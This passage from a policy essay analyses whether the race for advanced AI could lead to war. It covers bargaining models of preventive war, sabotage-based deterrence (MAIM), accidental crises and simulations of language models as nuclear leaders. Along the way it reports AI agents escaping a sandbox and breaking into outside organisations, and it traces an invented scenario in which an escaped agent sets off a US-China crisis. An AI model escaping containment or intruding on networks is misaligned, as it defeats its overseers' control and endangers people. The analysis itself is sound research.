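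A leader also has to want to use its lead for safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the American bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Measures that increase a lead can also increase enmity. If export restrictions doubled both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e), Δ/e would stay the same and the leader would be no more careful. So a lead can provide time for safety, but probably less than its supporters hope, and only if the leader chooses to use it that way.

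### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently, AI companies mostly used the race to argue for speed. In March 2025, as Abiri notes, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. But NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June 2026 for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in late July that they might need to slow down voluntarily.

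That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together, rather than asking their employers to stop.

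In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

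Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. One would expect this of a company in a race, because evaluators barely slow it down and may help reassure its rivals, while slowing down alone could make it lose the lead.

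*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their leaders' responses did not include an agreed limit on anyone's speed. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman accepted the proposal for evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and repeated his own idea that competitors should review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

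The incentives had not changed much either. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its sale for the year while it worked on safety. Telling investors that a company will earn less next year for the sake of safety is a more costly promise than posting agreement online.

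Some observers suspect that the large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a concern that *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, takes seriously. This is a reasonable suspicion about the details of any rules the companies propose. But it does not explain why more than a thousand employees signed the July statement, since many of them would gain less from such rules than their employers would. The danger is also no smaller if the companies are acting out of self-interest.

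A bigger problem with treating the statements as evidence of coming restraint is that a company would endorse a joint slowdown both in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would cheat, and in an assurance game, where it would not. According to the same column, Altman has called a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade unacceptable, which suggests that he thinks the loss would be very large. But the statements alone cannot show whether the companies need penalties or only reassurance. Their behaviour would be better evidence, especially if one of them visibly slowed down and the others had to choose whether to follow.

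A slowdown between states also has to appeal to the state that is behind. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Whatever China's other reasons, an agreement that preserved an American lead would offer it less than the even odds of the two-state game. If a laggard won only 30% of races when both sides were careful, but 90% when it alone went fast, it would gain by cheating on a careful rival for any L below 510, rather than 310. Continuing chip restrictions during the slowdown would make the offer even worse.

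Amodei admits that agreement with China would be difficult. ABC News describes the levels of agreement he has in mind, which range from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to shared testing before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. This order makes sense given the race, because neither government gives up much advantage by refusing to help people make biological weapons, but a speed limit restricts the progress they are competing over.

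He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A country with fewer missiles than its rival could still retaliate, so a small disadvantage was tolerable. If AI that improves itself turned a small lead into a large one, a country slightly behind when the limit took effect would have less reason to think it was safe.

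## Could the race for advanced AI lead to war?

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI can try to catch up, accept a weaker position, or attack while it still has the strength. Attacking to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called preventive war. P2, the premise that AI raises the danger of conflict, depends partly on whether a government could ever rationally choose such a war.

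### Why a state might fight now

Wars destroy lives and property, so two rivals can usually do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome a war would produce. Suppose two states claim land worth 100, one of them would win a war 80% of the time, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state expects 70 from fighting and the weaker one expects 10, so both gain from any deal that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such deals exist under very broad conditions, which makes it puzzling that rational governments ever fight.

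Fearon found two convincing explanations. The first is that governments know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do and have reasons to exaggerate both, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. The second is that a commitment problem can prevent a bargain, because one side cannot trust the other to honour it later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced commitment problems to large and rapid shifts in power. A state that will soon be much stronger can promise to keep treating its rival well, but once it is stronger it will do better by breaking the promise. The rival foresees this and uses its power while it can. Powell found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis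 of 1938.

In an invented example, two states divide stakes worth 1 in each of ten periods, and one of them is strong now but about to decline. If it fights now, it secures 0.7 of the stakes in every period but loses 1 once to the war itself, so fighting is worth 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the full 1 in the first period. After that, the rival is so strong that it has to give up only 0.1 in each of the nine later periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the declining state fights.

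Both states would do better than war if the rival could bind itself to hand over 0.6 in each later period. The rival would keep 3.6, compared with at most 3 from the war, even before its own losses. The declining state would get 1 + 9 × 0.6, or 6.4. But when the second period came, the rival would gain 0.5 per period by breaking its promise, and nobody could stop it.

Now suppose the shift in power is smaller, so that the declining state can still get 0.6 in each later period through its own strength. Peace is again worth 6.4 to it, this time without any need for trust, so it does not fight. It would fight if its later share were below about 0.56.

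| Situation of the declining state | Value of peace | Value of fighting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later share of 0.1, war costs 1 | 1.9 | 6 | War |
| Later share of 0.6, war costs 1 | 6.4 | 6 | Peace |
| Later share of 0.1, war costs 6 | 1.9 | 1 | Peace |
| 20% chance that its share falls to 0.1, otherwise 0.7; war costs 1 | 6.2 | 6 | Peace |
| 30% chance of the same fall; war costs 1 | 5.7 | 6 | War |

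The last two rows matter most for AI, because no government can be sure what a rival's AI will do. In this example, the declining state fights if it thinks the chance of the large shift is above about 24%. But the prospect of a very destructive war can deter it from fighting even when the shift is certain.

The example is simplified, with only two states, which care about the tenth period as much as the first and know all the figures. But it contains the four conditions in *War as a Commitment Problem*: nobody can commit to a future division, each side can use its power to lock in a share, doing so destroys part of the stakes, and power shifts over time. The weakest assumption is that a war settles the matter for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is serious for AI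 because bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but the researchers still know how to train the model, so the attacker may face the same shift again a few years later.

### Could AI shift power that far and that fast?

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), economic shifts of the required size and speed have been exceedingly rare. For AI to be an exception, it would probably have to give one state a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely.

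The argument that AI could do this starts with the possibility that AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. A developer could then run huge numbers of them at machine speed, and a lead of a few months could become enormous. The result might be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Its owner could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists some that proponents of this view expect, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Others worry about AI that could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or about a missile defence that could stop every missile.

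*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is some evidence about the pace of invention, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of how quickly an army can turn inventions into power over a nuclear-armed state.

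Specialists in war are more doubtful about that step. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, examines what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. In the chapter on nuclear weapons, Fearon argues that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder with decoys, random movements and command networks cut off from the internet. Even a perfect missile defence would not make the attacker safe, because the defender could smuggle a bomb into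 one of its cities or send one by underwater drone.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have already broken the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous even for the United States. If AI made one country enormously rich, it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the example, nuclear weapons make fighting more destructive and limit how far a declining state's share can fall, and both effects favour peace.

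That limit applies mainly to vital interests. Fearon accepts that a state with better AI might seize territory its opponent cares less about, or improve its chances in a conflict over Taiwan. Countermeasures also take time, and a state may feel exposed in the meantime. Fearon's confidence that engineers can seal off nuclear command systems now seems slightly less justified. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that its designers had expected to hold, although it was much less isolated than a nuclear command network should be.

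Other sceptics think power will shift gradually. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant drone design needs factories, trained crews and many decisions by people who disagree with one another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly compares the competition to a marathon, in which a country's progress depends on the benefits it accumulates from AI, less the harm from accidents and misuse. Spies might also copy the leading country's methods before that country could exploit them.

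Gradual change seems more likely than sudden change for anything a country has to manufacture. It is less safe to assume for cyberweapons, which need no factory, or for AI research, which AI is already speeding up. A sudden jump in AI capability might therefore produce a sudden advantage in hacking and a much slower one in submarines and missiles. This would not be a decisive advantage, but a rival government might not know that.

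### What governments believe

A state decides whether to attack based on what it expects. In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was technically impossible. AI makes such mistakes easier because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each believe that their AI gave them an advantage. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it could cause a war even without a large shift in power.

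Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that because the confusing period before AGI is the most dangerous, getting through it quickly and openly might be safer than lingering in it. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness, but an intense race gives both sides reasons for secrecy.

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A leading state may have new weapons and little fear of retaliation, and it will lose its advantage if its rival catches up, so it may want to act early, just as a declining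 state might.

The race for advanced AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI", according to the newsletter Import AI's summary of a later version of the RAND paper. In the policy exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first recommended more aggressive responses. The US government could carry these out only by bypassing its usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. However, an exercise is a weak guide to a real crisis.

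For now, neither leading power seems to expect sudden subjugation. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American rhetoric could change this. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a Chinese planner who took that literally would have to consider what losing would mean for China.

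Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same point to argue against Americans who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states will do whatever they must to survive, then a race for it invites a great-power war. Without such an advantage, the main military reason to race disappears. An advocate of racing could answer that the advantage might be large enough to pursue but too uncertain for China to start a war over. This position is coherent, but it depends on Chinese leaders being less impressed by the potential advantage than American leaders are.

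### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

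If MAIM worked, it would avoid the commitment problem. No state would have to trust a much stronger rival's promises, because each would stop its rivals from becoming much stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states already have the means to do this, because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A worried state could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if everything else had failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to disrupt it.

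**Visibility.** Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show what is running inside. A foreign government would have to rely on spies, who could easily miss something important. Even developers are often surprised by what their own models can do, and OpenAI was slow to discover the Medicare breach. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls this circular. The threat is supposed to let a state see the project, but the state cannot make a credible threat until it has seen the project.

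Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are right that a government unsure of a rival's progress might strike even without MAIM. But their reply defends MAIM only if announcing the threat reduces the danger, and announcing it could also lead a developer to hide its work more carefully.

A state that wants to deter an action has to make clear which action it means. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that mutual assured destruction has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger for AI be a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which would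 seem worth a war. For example, people might do 40% of the research this year, 20% next year and 5% the year after.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because a state knows when its power grid has failed and the attacker knows it meant harm. A company that automates a little more of its research may see this as ordinary business, so it could cross a vague threshold without realising that one existed.

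**Effectiveness.** Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it, since developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects to the proposal on the grounds that neither power could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this objection.

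The earlier example shows when a delay would be worthwhile. Suppose an attack keeps the declining state's share at 0.7 for a few periods before it falls to 0.1 anyway. If the state loses 1 by attacking, it has to keep the larger share for four periods to do better than under peace. If it loses only 0.2 by using a covert operation, two periods are enough. A state that loses little by sabotage might therefore carry out a lot of it, even with no hope of ending its rival's project. MIRI describes something like this in war games where American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other. The sabotage slowed both teams but did not deter either from continuing.

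**Escalation.** In a related criticism quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten more than the project, perhaps other industries or military targets, which is much closer to threatening war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better security could gradually rule out covert sabotage. If missiles were the only option left, they think the situation would become dangerously unstable.

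Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even an unsuccessful threat is useful. A determined state would have to protect its data centres with money it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also deny that sabotage is aggression, since they regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act. But the state building the AI would probably describe its project as defensive, and might sincerely believe this.

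These disputes lead to opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends that states hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by attacking it, and that they formally promise not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, including better ways to counter an opponent's new weapons. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace in the Cold War relied on each side's ability to survive a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on the ability to carry one out.

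Which advice is better depends largely on whether AI can give a country a decisive advantage. If it cannot, well-protected data centres remove a target and make a crisis calmer. But if AI can give such an advantage, the defences protect the project that rivals fear most, and those rivals may attack before the defences are finished. Fearon gives reasons to doubt that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence, so resilience looks like the safer policy at present. It would look worse if one country's AI research suddenly sped up and its rivals had no idea what it was producing.

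### What an agreement could change

An agreement could slow the shift in power. When power moves in small steps, a declining state is still strong enough after each step to insist on a reasonable share, and it can wait to see whether the next step comes. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself might help. A pause followed by a sudden leap would not, because the declining state would face the same choice just before the pause ended.

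It could also make AI programmes more visible. Governments that know roughly what their rivals have built are less likely to start a war over a weapon that doesn't exist. But as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* acknowledges, a government may also be alarmed by what it learns. A state that had put the chance of a large shift at 10% might inspect its rival's laboratories and raise its estimate to 40%, well above the 24% at which the state in the example fights. Visibility is safest when combined with a limit, because inspectors will then usually find that the project has kept to the limit.

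A promise to share future AI profits would not be enough to prevent war in the example. The declining state needs another 4.1 to make peace as good as war, but its rival has already given it everything available in the first period. Anything more would have to come later, when the rival could stop paying. The rival would have to share something it could not easily take back, such as a working copy of the technology or chips on the other state's territory. That would keep the balance of power more even, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities more widely.

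Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make promises of restraint believable. The obvious one is a public commitment, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. They see two difficulties with this. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and leaders who mean a promise can change their minds or lose office. A more ambitious idea is to train the AI to refuse to help subjugate other countries. Rivals would then need a way to confirm that the model they had examined was the one in use.

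The reassurance may not have to be perfect. A rival would have reason to fear American domination only if such an advantage is possible, the United States is on course to get it, and it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If China put the chance of each step at 65%, assuming the earlier ones, the chance of all three would be about 27%, enough for war in the example. A promise that lowered only the third figure to 50% would reduce the total to about 21%, and the state in the example would choose peace. Real governments do not calculate like this, but a promise they only partly trust can still matter when the threat depends on several uncertain steps.

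Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably be too weak if a rival was already convinced on all three points. An agreement would also do little about a secret project, or about one that could go from a legal level of capability to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. The negotiations could also face the problem in the third of Powell's cases, bargaining over future power. A limit on AI affects what each side can demand in every later dispute, so a state that is behind may see signing the treaty as giving up its chance to recover.

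An agreement between the United States and China might leave other nuclear powers afraid. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also observe that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it let AI systems design their own successors, since people might lose control of the result. A promise not to attack would not reassure those allies, because the government might be unable to make its AI comply.

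## Could AI systems set off a crisis that no state intended?

A preventive war is deliberate, but a state could also enter a war by accident if a machine, or an officer relying on one, made a mistake at a tense moment. P2 also covers this danger, which does not depend on superintelligence. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, overloading leaders with information and worsening existing blind spots in human judgement.

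### Decisions made too fast to review

In a crisis, leaders need time to find out what happened, take advice and consider whether the other side made a mistake. AI can take that time away. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese specialists fear that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

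Requiring a person to approve every action helps less than one might expect. If an AI system proposes 60 targets and a commander has ten minutes to approve them, the commander has ten seconds for each. That is too little time to check the evidence, so the commander's control is mostly formal.

Yet a military that takes longer to check AI output may lose to one that doesn't. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that American forces want AI partly because it speeds up decisions, and that they worry about falling behind China. No state wants to be the only slow one, which supports P3, the premise that no state can remove the danger by holding back alone.

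### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

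The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake.

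The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers might have questioned a chatbot's answer, but they usually trust documents in that format. These officers apparently did not know they were relying on a machine, whereas discussions of overtrust usually concern people who believe one too readily. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* also reports that American agencies have no single standard for checking what such tools produce.

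CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. One source said that the report "almost started a war", a claim that is hard to judge. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and the accusation led to a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous, and AI makes it easier for one analyst to turn a bad guess into an official-looking report.

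Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that people worry about rogue AI and ignore this nearer danger, in which humans supervised the AI throughout. That is fair, but this danger also seems easier to fix. The United States could make analysts label findings that came from AI and have someone check them against the original intelligence before any forces move. It could do so even if China did not, so P3 is much weaker for errors of this kind than for speed.

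### Systems that react to each other

Two automated systems could also start a conflict even if each worked as its designers intended. In The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on a network. Another country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

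If two systems each answer an intrusion with one 1.5 times as strong, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the original intrusion. If each response is 0.8 times as strong as the last, the tenth is about a tenth as strong as the original. When the systems scale their responses by different factors, the exchange dies out as long as the product of those factors is less than 1. A state whose rival has a factor of 1.5 can therefore stop the escalation on its own by keeping its own factor below two thirds.

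This is another partial exception to P3, but few generals would want to answer every attack with a weaker one. Neither side knows the other's factor, and a response that looks mild to the sender may look severe to the receiver. The two states could tell each other roughly how their automated defences behave, but this would also show an attacker how much it could get away with.

### Nuclear warning and retaliation

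Strategic stability means that rival powers have little reason to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after being attacked. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the possibility that AI could make it easy to detect submarines, which carry many of these weapons.

Fearon gave good reasons to doubt that any state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. But a state that merely fears that its submarines are vulnerable may take steps that make a false alarm more dangerous. It may keep other weapons on higher alert, plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or automate more of its response. The Soviet Union, for example, built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its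 leaders.

In 1983 the Soviet early warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Dnes.bg summarises in Bulgarian, Erin Dumbacher retells the case and argues that people must control early warning as well as the decision to launch. An AI system that analyses intelligence could report a mobilisation that was not happening, or a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) could convince a leader that an enemy was about to strike. A president who kept sole authority over nuclear weapons could therefore still use them because of a machine's mistake.

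### An AI agent mistaken for an attacker

The AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did not cause a military crisis. In an invented case, a similar agent might do so like this:

| Time | What happens | Where notification could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | An agent escapes from an American company's test, and the company's monitoring software raises an alert | The company tells the US government |
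| Monday, 16:00 | The agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company that supplies a missile command centre | Washington warns Beijing and helps it find the agent |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | Chinese defenders detect the intruder and trace it to American servers | Beijing asks Washington for an explanation before responding |
| Tuesday, 02:05 | A Chinese defensive system automatically attacks those servers, which the US military also uses | Beijing explains that the response was automatic and switches it off |
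| Tuesday, 03:00 | American officers see a Chinese attack on military computers and put forces on alert | The two leaders speak and agree to hold their forces back |
| Tuesday, 06:00 | Chinese leaders take the alert for preparations to attack, and retaliate for the original intrusion | Too late to prevent the first blow, though talks could still limit the next one |

Washington can best show that the attack was an accident by warning China on Monday afternoon, before China has noticed anything. That warning would be good evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would have no reason to reveal it. By Tuesday morning, a denial would be less convincing, since a guilty government would deny it too. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate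 attack was not under way. Washington could make a late denial more believable by shutting down the servers and handing over the agent's records, which a real attacker would be reluctant to do.

But the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, so a hotline between the United States and Australia would have carried no warning during that time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

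That threshold is hard to choose. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. But the agent in the example has not harmed anything by Monday afternoon. A threshold based on harm would rule out the most useful message, one sent before any damage is done, so the rule should also cover intrusions into especially sensitive places, even if they cause little or no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

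The whole chain of events is unlikely on an ordinary day. States constantly break into each other's networks, and the victims rarely respond with force. The same intrusion would be much more alarming during a confrontation over Taiwan, when officers would already be looking for signs of an attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment on how language models behave as national leaders in a crisis, using five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of model and starting point and scored every action by how much it escalated the conflict. All five models tended to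 escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Another experiment from 2024 compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in how the researchers framed the scenario. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple interventions that substantially reduced escalation in a game like the one Rivera and colleagues used. The early results may therefore depend as much on how people set up the models as on the models themselves.

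Payne's own experiment used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a fear that the other side would strike first. Twelve of the games had a deadline and the rest were open-ended.

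On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

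Payne recorded how often each model reached four levels of the ladder:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of a strategic strike (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland. The column for tactical use may overstate how often models fired anything, because a model that only threatened a strategic strike also scored above 450. The percentages are also based on small numbers, since each model took only 14 sides across the 21 games, so 7% is a single case.

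Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times through the accident rule. In one of these games, it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the simulation turned this into full nuclear war. An accident at a low level of conflict might have been survivable, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that there was almost no room for one.

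None of the models ever used the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When models did step back, they only became less violent. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

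GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It passed the mark for tactical use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have thought the model cautious. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

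Such simulations are useful for finding tendencies like this before a military adopts a model as an adviser, but they don't measure how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. The models played fictional leaders in a contest with a winner, and they had nobody to protect. Models released since then may also behave differently. In a real command system, a model's advice would pass through officers and officials who could reject it. But the quality of human review depends on the time and attention people give it. The false report about the Chinese ship got past several people before anyone checked it.

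### Could AI make a crisis calmer?

AI could also prevent some of these accidents. Software that compared the report on the Chinese ship with its original sources might have caught the mistake sooner. Better analysis of satellite images could reassure a government that its rival was not mobilising. If AI cut the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to think.

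They might not use the time to think, however. ChinaTalk asked Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials who worked on arms control, whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow. The answer depends largely on how people react to the better data. Suppose an early warning system gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, and its officers, who have learned to doubt it, believe only 1% of its false alarms. AI then cuts the number of false alarms to a tenth. If the officers come to trust the system and believe 20% of those that remain, they will believe twice as many false alarms as before. The improved system is safer only if they believe fewer than 10% of the remaining false alarms.

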